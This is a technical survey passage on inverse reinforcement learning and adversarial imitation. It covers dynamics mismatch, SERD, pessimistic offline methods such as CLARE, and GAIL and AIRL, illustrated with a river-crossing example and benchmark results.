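*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) presents a method that collects expert demonstrations under several different dynamics. The method first cycles through the available environments, then asks the expert to demonstrate in whichever one has the most left to teach it. After n rounds, the worst loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments shrinks roughly as 1/n, regardless of how many environments there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In the river example, a few demonstrations at the shallow stream would expose the invented penalty. The method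 removes the ambiguity in the reward, but it assumes that the learner knows each environment's transition probabilities, so it does not correct errors in the transition model.

### When expert and learner have different dynamics

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, study an expert and a learner whose environments differ, such as two cars with different handling. The learner receives the expert's state frequencies and looks for a policy that reproduces them in its own environment. Viano and colleagues compare this policy with the one it would have learned had the expert demonstrated in the learner's environment. They prove that the two differ in value by at most

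γRmax/(1−γ)² × (largest L1 distance between the two sets of transition probabilities)

where Rmax is the largest absolute reward. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, and the bound takes the worst pair instead of an average. They suggest using it to decide how accurate a learned simulator must be. The theorem measures performance in the learner's environment, which would then be the simulator, so carrying the result over to the real environment takes the simulation lemma as well.

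One of their examples shows reward absorption in its simplest form. From the start state, action 1 leads to a good state worth 1 per step, and action 2 leads to a bad state worth −1 per step. For the expert, action 1 instead leads to the bad state with probability ε, but for the learner it always leads to the good state. The expert always picks action 1, and the learner matches how often the expert ends up in each state by picking action 2 with probability ε, treating the expert's bad luck as a preference. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the learner's return by 19.8 from a possible 99.

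The loss in this example is γ/(1−γ) times the distance, which is smaller than the bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ), or 100 here. Viano and colleagues call their bound tight based on this example, but it shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, not that it can grow with the square of the horizon.

Their remedy trains the learner against an opponent that takes over with a fixed probability and makes the worst available move. With the right probability, the loss in the example disappears. They tested the method on four gridworlds and a similar task with a more complicated reward, where noise sent the expert to a random cell up to 20 per cent of the time and the learner up to 10 per cent. The standard method got worse as the difference between the two noise levels grew, while the robust method stayed near the performance of a planner that knew the true reward. The robust method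 did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases where the expert's environment had little noise. The main comparison shows results for the best of several opponent strengths. Someone without the true reward would have to guess that setting from a rough estimate of the mismatch.

### Which errors do no harm

A learner doesn't need an accurate model of everything. Dann and colleagues recommend accuracy in the region that relevant policies reach, and consider it usually infeasible and unnecessary to match the environment everywhere. Even in that region, some errors are harmless. For example, if a television in the room shows static, a model that ignores the static predicts the picture badly but still predicts every policy's value perfectly.

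For a fixed reward, the loss relative to the expert splits into three parts:

V(expert) − V(learner) = [V(expert) − V̂(expert)] + [V̂(expert) − V̂(learner)] + [V̂(learner) − V(learner)]

The first bracket depends on errors along the expert's route, which the demonstrations cover. The second is never positive if the learner's policy is the best one in the model. The third does harm only if the model overrates the learner's final policy. So the learner matches the expert if the model is accurate where the expert goes and not too favourable where the learner's final policy goes. The road looks better than the ford whenever the model predicts a success rate below 80 per cent at the ford. A model that predicts 79 per cent is badly wrong but does no harm, while one that predicts 81 per cent leaves the learner 6 worse off per trip.

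Pessimism, which lowers predicted values where the model is uncertain, addresses the third bracket. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that pessimism reduces the coverage its guarantees require, from data covering every candidate policy to data covering only the policy to be matched. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, argues that keeping an agent where its model is reliable gives up any improvement beyond that region. This loss matters little when the goal is only to match the expert.

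Recovering a reward that works elsewhere is harder because it requires an accurate model of the actions the expert declined. The guarantee that Zeng and colleagues prove does not cover this case. Errors at the ford barely affect it, so the reward on water can be wrong by the full 7. An overly cautious model distorts the reward too. If the model predicts that wading always fails, the planner takes the road and loses nothing, but the ford now appears to be worth 2 instead of 4, so the learned reward must include a bonus of 2 for stepping into water to explain the expert's rare crossings. At another river, where wading is worth 9 and the road 10, that bonus makes the agent wade.

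## Repairing the model without new interaction

A learner that cannot interact with the environment can still correct its transition model using existing data. Some methods use the expert's choices. For example, a traveller who passes a ford 100 times without wading across probably has a reason to avoid it. Other methods add recordings of less skilled travellers, who may have tried the crossing, and make the learner avoid actions whose outcomes are still uncertain.

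### Evidence from an expert who stays dry

Suppose the learner knows that the expert has no particular dislike of water. If the ford succeeds with probability p, wading is worth 12p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 10p. At p = 0.9 the expert would wade on 73 per cent of trips, so 100 trips without a crossing would be practically impossible. At p = 0.45 the chance of 100 trips without a crossing would be about 5 per cent. The 100 demonstrations are therefore strong evidence against a safe ford, even though the ford's row in the table of counts is empty.

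Herman and colleagues turned this reasoning into an algorithm called SERD, for "simultaneous estimation of rewards and dynamics". It has three unknowns: the reward, the transition probabilities that the expert believes in, and the real ones. SERD looks for the values that make the demonstrations most likely:

log-likelihood = Σ [ log π(a|s) + log P̂(s′|s,a) ]

The sum runs over every recorded step. A table of counts maximises the second term on its own. The first term measures how likely the expert's choices are under the policy π. This policy comes from the three equations of maximum causal entropy, so it depends on the reward and on the expert's beliefs about the transitions.

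SERD starts from a simple estimate of the transition model based on the recorded transitions. It then solves the equations for Q and V, computes the policy, works out how the log-likelihood would respond to a small change in each parameter, and moves every parameter a little in the direction that helps. For the first term, the response to a change in one parameter (written ∂) is

∂ log π(a|s) = ∂Q(s,a) − Σₐ′ π(a′|s) ∂Q(s,a′)

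∂Q(s,a) = ∂r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ ∂P̂(s′|s,a) V(s′) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) ∂Q(s′,a′)

The three parts of ∂Q are the change in the immediate reward, the change in where the action leads, and the change in the value of everything that follows. Because ∂Q appears on both sides, SERD applies the second equation repeatedly until the values converge. Herman and colleagues prove convergence and show that the error shrinks by a factor of γ per sweep.

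At the ford, a small increase in p raises the value of wading by ten times as much and does not change the value of taking the road. If the model currently has p = 0.9, each recorded trip by road contributes 0 − 0.73 × 10 = −7.3 to the gradient for p. The expert's choices therefore lower the model's estimate of the success rate, even though no demonstration includes a crossing.

SERD takes more computation because it needs a value of ∂Q for every state, action and parameter, on top of the usual inner loop. With 47 parameters and a grid with 65,536 values of Q, like the one Abbeel and Ng used, it would have to recompute about three million values of ∂Q at every step.

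### The satellite-image test

Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a grid laid over a satellite image. On open ground, a move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped to the left or right. In forest, it succeeded with probability 0.3 and otherwise had a random result. The expert therefore had to weigh short cuts through the trees against longer routes in the open. The reward had two weights, one for the brightness of a cell, which favoured roads, and one for the goal. The transition model had 45 parameters because it allowed five outcomes for each of nine cases: four moves in forest, four in the open, and staying put.

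The experiments compared SERD with maximum causal entropy learning and with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which reweights sampled runs until their feature totals match the expert's. The two comparison methods used transition models estimated from smoothed counts. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to predict new ones well, and its transition model and policy were closer to the true ones. The relative entropy method did worst, probably because it builds on the 2008 version of maximum entropy learning, which handles random outcomes incorrectly.

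Herman and colleagues then applied each learned reward and transition model to a second satellite image and computed a new policy there. SERD again predicted the expert's behaviour best. This is a useful test because states and actions that the expert rarely tried on the old map can become common on the new one.

The test was favourable to SERD in two ways. It assumed that the expert knew the true transition probabilities, so both terms of the likelihood could help estimate the same model. All forest cells also shared one set of probabilities, so each detour around a patch of trees was evidence about every other patch. The learner saw choices from all over the map, which gave it plenty of data for estimating 47 unknowns.

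### Is the ford dangerous, or does the expert dislike water?

In most applications the reward is unknown too, and then a single fork is not enough to identify the success rate p. If stepping into water has reward r, wading is now worth r + 2 + 10p, and we can infer only this total from the expert's choices. The total is 4 for a success rate of 0.2 with no penalty, and also for a success rate of 0.9 with a penalty of 7. Both combinations predict that the expert wades once in 400 trips, so we cannot tell them apart however many choices we observe at this fork.

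An algorithm will still return an answer, but that answer may depend on the units used. Suppose gradient ascent starts from a success rate of p = 0.9 and a penalty of r = 0, and uses only the choices. If the programmer stores the success rate as a fraction, each step changes p ten times as much as r, and the ascent stops near p = 0.21 with a penalty of 0.07. With the success rate stored as a percentage, the ascent stops near p = 0.89 with a penalty of 6.9, which fits the choices equally well.

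A second fork resolves this if it has the same water but different rewards. Suppose the road is again worth 10 and a failed crossing 2, but a successful crossing is worth 22. If the ford is dangerous, wading is worth 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 2 = 6, and the expert wades on 1.8 per cent of trips. If it is safe but disliked, wading is worth 0.9 × 22 + 0.1 × 2 − 7 = 13, and the expert wades on 95 per cent. A single recorded trip by road at the second fork is about 21 times as likely if the ford is dangerous as it is if the ford is safe but disliked.

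With enough trips, the learner can solve for both unknowns. The log odds of wading equal the value of wading minus the value of the road, which is −6 at the first fork and −4 at the second. These differ by 2, which must equal 10p, so p = 0.2 and r = 0. This works only if the water is equally dangerous in both places, the expert dislikes it equally in both, and the learner knows what the far banks are worth.

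Villin and colleagues vary the dynamics while keeping the reward fixed. At the second fork, only the stakes change. Either approach can work, but theirs needs new demonstrations, while the existing recordings might already include the second fork.

Economists have worked on the same problem for decades. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that a standard economic model of decisions over time gives the same formula for choice probabilities as maximum causal entropy. But in the economic model, people always take their best option, and their choices look random only because the researcher cannot see everything that affects those choices. Economists often also assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs about what will happen are correct. Herman and colleagues made the same assumption in their test.

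Without that assumption, the researcher needs another restriction. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) reviews results that recover beliefs and payoffs together using an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some observed variable affects one unknown but not the other. The far bank's value plays a similar role at the second fork, since it changes the stakes without changing the water. In one application, researchers found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased, and assuming unbiased beliefs made the estimated effects of competition substantially too small.

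### A prior on how much the expert knows

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the assumption about the expert's knowledge adjustable. Their method estimates the reward and the expert's internal model of the environment by maximising the average, over the recorded steps, of

log π(a|s) + λ log P̂(s′|s,a)

The second term is a prior, and λ expresses how accurate the expert's beliefs are likely to be. If λ is close to zero, the internal model can be anything that explains the choices, but as λ grows, it has to agree more closely with the recorded transitions.

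They describe SERD as roughly the case with no prior. This is true of its general form, which gives the expert's beliefs their own parameters. But the version Herman and colleagues tested uses the same parameters for the beliefs and the real dynamics, which amounts to λ = 1.

Wei and colleagues show why a very small λ is dangerous. The method can make an expert's action look good either by raising its reward or by predicting an unrealistically good outcome for it. On a 5 × 5 grid with 100 demonstrations, they trained one version with λ = 0.001 and examined its simulated runs. Many contained illegal diagonal moves, which tended to point towards the goal. A conventional method, which fits the transition model first and then keeps it fixed, also produced illegal moves, but in random directions. Illegal moves were less common with λ at 0.5 or 10, and the estimated reward was more accurate. The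 true goal should receive a weight of 1, and it received 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.36 with the conventional method, and just over 0.4 with either of the larger values.

A large λ also has a less obvious effect. When the model is accurate along the expert's route, the discounted log-likelihood of the expert's choices reduces to

(expert's total reward in the real environment) − (learner's best value in the model)

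where the learner's value includes the bonus for randomness. The method maximises this over the reward, as usual, but also over the model. It can increase the difference by making the model worse for the learner wherever the data do not constrain it. At a ford that nobody has crossed, this means lowering the success rate. The result is a form of pessimism without a separate penalty, because the learner plans against the worst model that still fits the recorded transitions.

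They tested two versions on three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d), with ten expert trajectories and one of three larger sets of recordings for the transition model. Their algorithms scored best in six of the nine combinations and close to the best in two more. In the last, HalfCheetah with recordings from a policy's early training, a method with an explicit penalty did clearly better. Wei and colleagues suspect their worst-case model was too cautious there, since those recordings cover little of the expert's route. The fuller version's score could also swing between near-optimal and mediocre during training.

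Their performance guarantee still depends on coverage. The bound measures the model's error on the expert's visits and multiplies it by C + 1, where C is the largest ratio of the learner's visits to the expert's at any state-action pair. For a learner that always takes the ford, C is about 400.

### Constraints instead of probabilities

In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test of the SERD idea since 2016. They assume the reward is known, though an extension also learns it. They consider this assumption reasonable in intensive care, where doctors can say which outcomes are good but cannot predict how a patient's body will respond. Their method replaces the first term of SERD's likelihood with hard constraints. In each state, any action the expert took must be worth at least ε more than any action the expert never took, and the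 values of the actions the expert took must be within ε of each other. Among the models that satisfy these constraints, the method looks for the one closest to the recorded counts.

With ε = 1 and no penalty on water, the constraint at the fork is 2 + 10p ≤ 9, so the ford's success rate p can be at most 70 per cent. This bound is enough to keep the planner on the road. If 100 demonstrations contained no crossing, maximum likelihood would push the estimate down to p = 0, where the expert has least reason to wade. However, the constraint treats a missing action as a bad one, even when the expert passed through a state only once and had several good options.

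In ten randomly generated environments with 15 states each, the constrained method picked a near-optimal action in 76 per cent of states, compared with 54 per cent for the SERD-type method and 43 per cent for the count-based method. In a gridworld, the constrained and SERD-type methods tied at 65 per cent, but a version that averages over many plausible models reached 78 per cent. The constrained method was much faster, taking about a third of a second in the gridworld against roughly two minutes.

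These experiments weaken one of SERD's original claims, that using the expert's choices makes the transition model more accurate. In the random environments, the SERD-type method's transition model was no more accurate than one estimated from plain counts, and in the gridworld it was slightly more accurate. Herman and colleagues had found a clear improvement, probably because their 45 parameters applied across a whole map. When each state has its own transition probabilities, an expert's choice in one state helps little in estimating those of another.

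The constrained method's advantage in the random environments also nearly disappeared when Benac and colleagues changed the reward. It chose a near-optimal action in 50 per cent of states, against 46 per cent for both SERD and counts, a difference well within the spread of the results. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it matched the doctors' acceptable actions every time, compared with 56 per cent for SERD. But the constraints require the recorded actions to rank best, so a perfect match is nearly guaranteed and does not show that the model predicts patients correctly. A more informative example is a treatment that doctors never gave in a certain state. The SERD-type model put all its probability on a single outcome, which is implausible for a patient's response to an untried treatment.

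### Pessimism and its price

If the model may still be wrong, the learner can at least avoid relying on it. A pessimistic method subtracts a penalty from the value of each state-action pair:

Q̂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P̂(s′|s,a) V̂(s′) − Γ(s,a)

The penalty Γ grows with the uncertainty of the model's estimate. (A learner that can explore will often add a bonus instead, to encourage it to try uncertain options.) The model predicts a value of 11 for the ford, which a penalty of 2 reduces to 9. The road is worth 10, so the planner takes the road and avoids the loss of 6 per trip that the wrong model would have caused.

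It would do the same at a ford that really was worth 11 but that nobody had recorded, and lose 1 per trip. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a pessimistic policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value is high. This loss matters little to a learner that only has to match the expert.

Pessimism is less helpful for recovering the reward. With the uncertainty penalty of 2, the model predicts that the expert wades on 27 per cent of trips, while the demonstrations show one in 400. The reward update makes up the difference with a false penalty of 5 on water, instead of 7. At the shallow stream, where wading always succeeds, an agent with this reward would wade on 5 per cent of trips and the expert on 88 per cent. An uncertainty penalty of exactly 7 would leave the reward correct, and a larger one would create a bonus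 for getting wet. The expert's choices fix only the sum of the reward, the uncertainty penalty and the model's prediction, so the learned reward depends on which uncertainty penalty someone chose.

The penalty also needs a measure of uncertainty, which usually comes from an ensemble of neural networks trained on the same transitions. Each network predicts an average next state and a spread around it, and the penalty is often the largest spread that any of them predicts. This spread only roughly measures how much the model has left to learn. A crossing that fails at random has a wide spread even after a million recordings, and a network may predict a narrow spread for states that are missing from its training data. The simulated robots in the main benchmarks behave almost deterministically, so a wide spread there mostly reflects a poor fit.

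### CLARE: pessimism inside the reward

Yue and colleagues designed CLARE for a learner with two datasets, a small one from the expert and a cheaper, more varied one from other policies. Neither contains rewards. CLARE trains an ensemble on all the transitions and then alternates between improving the policy inside the model and updating the reward. The reward update lowers the following loss:

Z × (average reward on simulated runs) − (average reward on expert data) − (average of β × reward on all data) + (a term that keeps rewards small)

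Here Z is a normalising constant. The first two terms are ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which lowers the reward where the learner goes and raises it where the expert goes. The third term, which is new, gives each recorded pair its own weight β. A positive β raises the reward at that pair, whether or not the expert produced the recording. When simulated behaviour is far from any trusted data, nothing offsets the first term, so the reward there falls.

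Yue and colleagues derive the weights from their bound on the gap between the learner and the expert. The bound adds the model's error on the learner's simulated visits, multiplied by 2γ/(1−γ), to the distance between those visits and the expert's. It is smallest when the learner follows the expert except at state-action pairs where the multiplied error is more than 2 above its lowest value. With γ = 0.99 the multiplier is 198, so minimising the bound means avoiding any pair where the model misplaces about 1 per cent more probability than at its most accurate pair.

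The true error is unknown, so the practical version instead uses the ensemble's largest predicted spread and a threshold u. It removes the weight from expert pairs whose spread is above u and distributes it evenly over all pairs below u, including those from non-experts. If half of the expert's pairs are above the threshold and 99 per cent of all pairs below it come from non-experts, nearly half of the behaviour that CLARE is meant to reproduce is non-expert behaviour.

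Each dataset in the main comparison contained 10,000 recorded steps. "Medium" recordings come from a partly trained policy. The table gives CLARE's average scores over seven training runs.

| Data | Walker2d | Hopper | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 expert steps | 4,991 | 2,605 | 3,940 | 4,975 |
| 5,000 expert, 5,000 medium | 3,613 | 2,135 | 3,879 | 4,889 |
| 5,000 expert, 5,000 random | 2,874 | 1,892 | 1,960 | 1,114 |
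| Average score of the expert data | 5,010 | 3,603 | 5,172 | 10,749 |

CLARE had the best score of the six methods in 11 of the 12 cases. With random data mixed in, behavioural cloning scored 18 on Walker2d, because it copied the random actions along with the expert's. Each mixture replaced half of the expert data with non-expert data, and the scores fell every time, so the table does not show that extra non-expert data help. A fairer test would keep the expert data fixed and add non-expert data to it.

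Yue and colleagues also tried a simpler combination, using a pessimistic reinforcement learning algorithm in the inner loop and leaving the reward update unchanged. It never scored above 114, which suggests that pessimism has to enter the reward itself.

### Offline maximum likelihood: pessimism in the planner

The method of Zeng and colleagues gives reason to doubt that conclusion, because it leaves the reward update almost unchanged and works well. It has two stages. The learner first fits an ensemble to a set of transitions and turns the largest predicted spread into a penalty. Then it looks for the reward under which the best policy in the penalised model makes the expert's recorded actions most likely. Each update moves the reward's parameters by

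α × (gradient of total reward on an expert run − gradient of total reward on a simulated run)

which is the usual comparison with the expert, except that the simulated run takes place in the learned model. To avoid a complete inner loop, the method makes one improvement to the policy, then one small change to the reward, and repeats. If the reward changes slowly enough, the policy keeps up with it.

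Since the model's errors affect the likelihood only at pairs the expert visits, the learner needs good data only there. To bring the result within ε of the best achievable log-likelihood, the number of transitions has to be at least about

constant × (number of pairs the expert visits) × (number of states the expert visits) / ((1−γ)² ε²)

times a logarithm, with enough samples at every one of those pairs. The size of the rest of the environment does not appear. The full guarantee also requires a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

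The experiments used neural networks instead, with 5,000 "expert demonstrations", probably single steps rather than whole runs. The transition data came from a medium policy, from data recorded during that policy's training ("medium-replay"), or from a mixture of medium and expert behaviour.

| Method and transition data | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline maximum likelihood, medium | 7,641 | 2,453 | 3,989 |
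| Offline maximum likelihood, medium-replay | 9,237 | 3,046 | 3,995 |
| Offline maximum likelihood, medium-expert | 11,231 | 3,347 | 4,201 |
| CLARE, medium-expert | 623 | 3,350 | 960 |
| Behavioural cloning, expert data only | 4,472 | 2,801 | 2,329 |
| Expert | 12,175 | 3,512 | 5,384 |

The method did best when the transitions covered the expert's route, as expected from the theorem. Medium-quality recordings still helped on HalfCheetah, where the method scored 7,641 compared with 4,472 for cloning, but on Hopper the method scored below cloning with the same kind of data.

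These results for CLARE are hard to reconcile with its own paper, where it scored almost 5,000 on HalfCheetah. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to non-expert transitions greatly outnumbering the expert's, which leads CLARE to match the combined behaviour instead of the expert's. This explanation fits the way CLARE's weights work, and in the CLARE paper's tests at least half of the data came from the expert. But these are a competitor's runs, and CLARE matched the new method on Hopper, so the size of the gap may partly reflect tuning.

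Zeng and colleagues succeeded with a method similar to the simple combination that failed for Yue and colleagues. The results may differ because of the amount of data for the transition model, or because of details of the two pessimistic algorithms. Either way, pessimism in the planner can be enough.

Zeng and colleagues also used the reward learned with medium-expert data to label the medium-replay transitions, then trained a new policy on those labels. The policy performed about as well as one learned directly from the medium-replay data. This shows that the reward carries over to other recordings of the same robot, but not that it would still work if the dynamics changed, which is when an invented penalty would cause harm.

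### Later work without new interaction

Recent work has simplified these methods more than it has overturned them. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, removes both the transition model and the separate policy. The method learns Q directly from recorded transitions, with a term that lowers the value of actions missing from the data, and then sets the reward to whatever would produce that Q:

r(s,a) ≈ Q(s,a) − γ log Σₐ′ exp Q(s′,a′)

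Park reports better results than behavioural cloning and two other imitation methods on the usual simulated robots. The comparison leaves out CLARE and offline maximum likelihood, the two methods whose transition models Park's method removes, so it does not show that the model was unnecessary. The equations also have a problem. As Park points out, the likelihood of the expert's actions has no gradient with respect to the reward once Q is fixed. The updates used instead draw on the whole dataset, and they seem to favour recorded actions in general over unrecorded ones, not the expert's specifically.

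*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) is more critical of offline maximum likelihood. It calls the method essentially a neural-network version of an older technique from economics, which first estimates choice probabilities and then infers the values behind them. It describes pessimism as "orthogonal to the underlying estimator", so one could add it to any of the alternatives. The note also points out that the guarantees do not extend directly to neural networks, which the experiments use. These points do not contradict the benchmark scores, but they suggest that the penalty and the extra transitions, rather than the likelihood formulation, may explain them.

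*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) tries to do without pessimism in ordinary reinforcement learning. It shows that many model-free offline methods in effect give the lowest possible reward to every state-action pair outside the data. At the river, an agent trained this way would avoid every unrecorded ford, even a safe one. But agents in that setting learn from recorded rewards, whereas in inverse reinforcement learning a reward update may compensate for the model's errors. Nobody has yet shown in these benchmarks that inverse reinforcement learning can drop pessimism as well. Even the method of Wei and colleagues, which has no explicit penalty, plans against a worst-case model.

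Someone also has to choose the degree of pessimism without running the policy. Yue and colleagues found that the best threshold u varied from task to task and treated it as a setting to tune. Benac and colleagues chose their ε by checking predicted actions against held-out records. This can be done offline, but held-out records from the same expert contain as few crossings of the ford as the training data do. The check can therefore detect a penalty too weak to keep the learner on the road, but not one so strong that it rules out a safe ford.

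## Why adversarial imitation needs few demonstrations and many environment samples

The demonstrations of an expert who never crosses the ford don't show how often crossing succeeds, but a learner that can act in the environment can find out by trying. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, relies on this kind of interaction. It has no transition model and uses the demonstrations only to estimate how often the expert visits each state-action pair.

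### From reward learning to a classifier

Ho and Ermon began by asking which policy results from learning a reward by maximum causal entropy and then optimising a policy for that reward. They proved that it is the policy that minimises

mismatch(π) − (entropy bonus of π)

mismatch(π) = max over rewards r of [ expert's return − return of π − penalty(r) ]

The penalty discourages rewards that fit a small dataset too closely. The mismatch is the maximum, over all rewards, of the expert's expected return minus the learner's, minus the penalty. Finding the reward and matching the expert's occupancy measure are dual forms of the same optimisation problem. Older algorithms search over rewards and run a full inner loop of reinforcement learning for each candidate. GAIL optimises the policy to match the expert's occupancy measure and doesn't run an inner loop to completion.

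The choice of penalty determines the algorithm. A penalty that rules out everything except weighted sums of known features gives the distance between feature totals that Abbeel and Ng use, which works only if someone has chosen good features. GAIL's penalty allows any reward that is positive everywhere, and it is severe when the expert's recorded steps earn close to zero. With this penalty, the mismatch becomes

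max over D of [ Σ ρ_expert(s,a) log D(s,a) + Σ ρ_π(s,a) log(1 − D(s,a)) ]

D is the discriminator, a neural network that estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. Ho and Ermon define D as the probability that the pair came from the learner. The expression is the usual training objective for a classifier. Up to a constant, its maximum over D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is zero only when they are identical.

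For a fixed policy, setting the derivative to zero at each pair gives the best discriminator, and from it the reward that the learner receives:

D(s,a) = ρ_expert(s,a) / (ρ_expert(s,a) + ρ_π(s,a))

reward(s,a) = −log(1 − D(s,a)) = log(1 + ρ_expert(s,a)/ρ_π(s,a))

A state-action pair that the expert never visits earns a reward of 0. A pair that the expert and learner visit equally often earns log 2, or 0.69, and one that the expert visits twice as often as the learner earns 1.10. If the learner at the fork starts by choosing either route with equal probability, the road earns about 1.10, because the expert takes it almost every time, about twice as often as the learner. Wading earns about 0.005. The learner therefore shifts towards the road, even though no one told it that the ford is dangerous.

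Each round of GAIL has three steps. The learner runs its current policy and records the states and actions. The discriminator takes one gradient step towards telling these apart from the expert's. Then the policy takes a step in the direction

average over the learner's steps of [ ∇ log π(a|s) × Q(s,a) ]

where Q(s,a) is the discounted sum of the discriminator's rewards after the learner took a in s. Actions that led to expert-like behaviour become more probable. P appears nowhere in this formula, because the averages come from real runs. The gradient estimates are noisy, so Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in one step.

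### A policy, but no reusable reward

GAIL returns a policy, but its discriminator is not useful as a reward afterwards, as Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every pair, so the road and the ford both earn 0.69. These equal rewards cannot be used to train a new traveller for a new river.

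Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), builds a reward into the discriminator:

D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s))

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The classifier D now includes the learner's action probability π(a|s), so when D settles at 0.5, f must equal log π(a|s) and therefore retains what the classifier learned about the expert. If f could be any function of state and action, it would only record which actions the expert prefers in the training environment. An agent trained on that reward would repeat the expert's actions even where they no longer lead to the same states. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward g that depends only on the state and a term built from a function h, which can absorb the value of getting closer to the goal. To transfer the reward, one keeps g and discards h.

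The split provably recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, the environment is deterministic, and its states are sufficiently connected. The river environment is not deterministic. For the discriminator to be perfect, f must be about −6 at the ford whether the crossing succeeds or fails, because the log of the expert's probability of wading is about −6. With the true values in place of h, f is 2 after a successful crossing and −8 after a failed one, so it equals −6 only on average. The lack of determinism may not matter much in practice, since AIRL also recovered the true reward in a test with 16 states and randomly drawn transitions.

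In the most demanding test, Fu and colleagues learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" robot, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. An agent trained on the AIRL reward learned to crawl with the other two and scored 130, less than half of the 316 reached by training on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59. Restricting the reward to states also hurts performance when the reward doesn't need to transfer. In the original HalfCheetah environment, the state-only version scored 892, compared with 1,840 for a version whose reward could depend on the action.

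Unlike the model-based methods, AIRL doesn't need an invented penalty on water, because its learner experiences the river's true success rate.

### Why a few demonstrations are enough

Ho and Ermon report that with four demonstrations on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, GAIL scored 3,614 and behavioural cloning scored 51, while the expert scored 3,571. On HalfCheetah, GAIL scored 4,516, behavioural cloning −494 and the expert 4,463. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs, which is the source of the 200 expert transitions from 4 trajectories that *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives for most tasks of this kind.

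Adversarial imitation can work with few demonstrations because they only have to show where the expert goes, while in the model-based methods they also have to show what the actions do. GAIL needs no recorded crossing of the ford, because the learner crosses it during training. Likewise, no recording shows how to steer back from the verge, but the learner finds that steering back leads to states with higher reward, and it improves with practice.

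Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) give a very small example in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*. Each run lasts two steps and starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In either state, the expert's action earns 1 and leads to state 1 or state 2, while the other action earns nothing and leads to a third state with no exit and no reward. The learner has two demonstrations. Both start in state 1, and one moves to state 2 at the second step.

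Neither demonstration shows what to do in state 2 at the first step, so cloning picks an action at random there. It picks the wrong one in a quarter of all runs and loses both rewards, for an average loss of 0.5. Matching the expert's visits at the second step reduces this loss to zero. The wrong action puts the learner in the trap at that step, where the expert never is, so the learner can match the expert only by acting correctly at the first step. Matching the first step alone doesn't help, because neither demonstration starts in state 2 and no action there can match them.

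The trap represents a robot falling over. In a larger version with 20 states, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, cloning lost 999 of the possible 1,000, and the adversarial method lost 0.7. On Hopper, also with one demonstration, cloning scored 2,543 below the expert, and the adversarial method scored 33 below. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019) also finds experimentally that matching the expert's distribution over states contributes most to adversarial methods' advantage over cloning.

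The advantage depends on the task, though. Xu and colleagues also construct tasks in which every state leads only back to itself. A mistake there doesn't change which states come later, so matching later steps can't correct it, and the loss can grow in proportion to the length of the run. Their analysis also assumes that the learner knows the transition probabilities. A learner that doesn't know them has to run its policy to find out which states it reaches, and this requires environment samples.

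### Where the environment steps go

The appendix to Ho and Ermon's paper lists how much interaction they allowed for each task.

| Task | Rounds × steps per round | Environment steps | Smallest set of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, Acrobot, Mountain Car | 300 × 5,000 | 1.5 million | 1 |
| Reacher | 200 × 50,000 | 10 million | 4 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, Ant | 500 × 50,000 | 25 million | 4 |
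| Humanoid | 1,500 × 50,000 | 75 million | 80 |

With four demonstrations on Hopper, the learner takes 125,000 steps for every expert step in its data. A physical robot making 20 decisions a second would need two weeks without a break to take 25 million steps.

Much of GAIL's need for environment samples comes from its need for fresh data. The policy gradient is an average over the states and actions that the current policy visits. After each update, the old runs come from a policy that the learner no longer uses, so GAIL collects another 50,000 steps. TRPO keeps each update small, so training takes many rounds.

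The reward also changes as the learner improves. When the learner wades on half its trips, the reward for taking the road is 1.10. When it wades on a tenth of them, that reward falls to 0.75, although the river hasn't changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning can keep refining its estimate of an action's value, but here the correct value changes with every update of the discriminator.

The learner must also discover good actions by trial and error because, unlike in DAgger, no expert corrects it. A learner that chooses between the two routes at the fork with equal probability will wade on about 500 of its first 1,000 trips, and the current will sweep it away on about 400 of those 500.

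Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL is "not particularly sample efficient in terms of environment interaction". A conference reviewer of the draft had asked them to emphasize this limitation more, calling it "a bit obscured" in the discussion.

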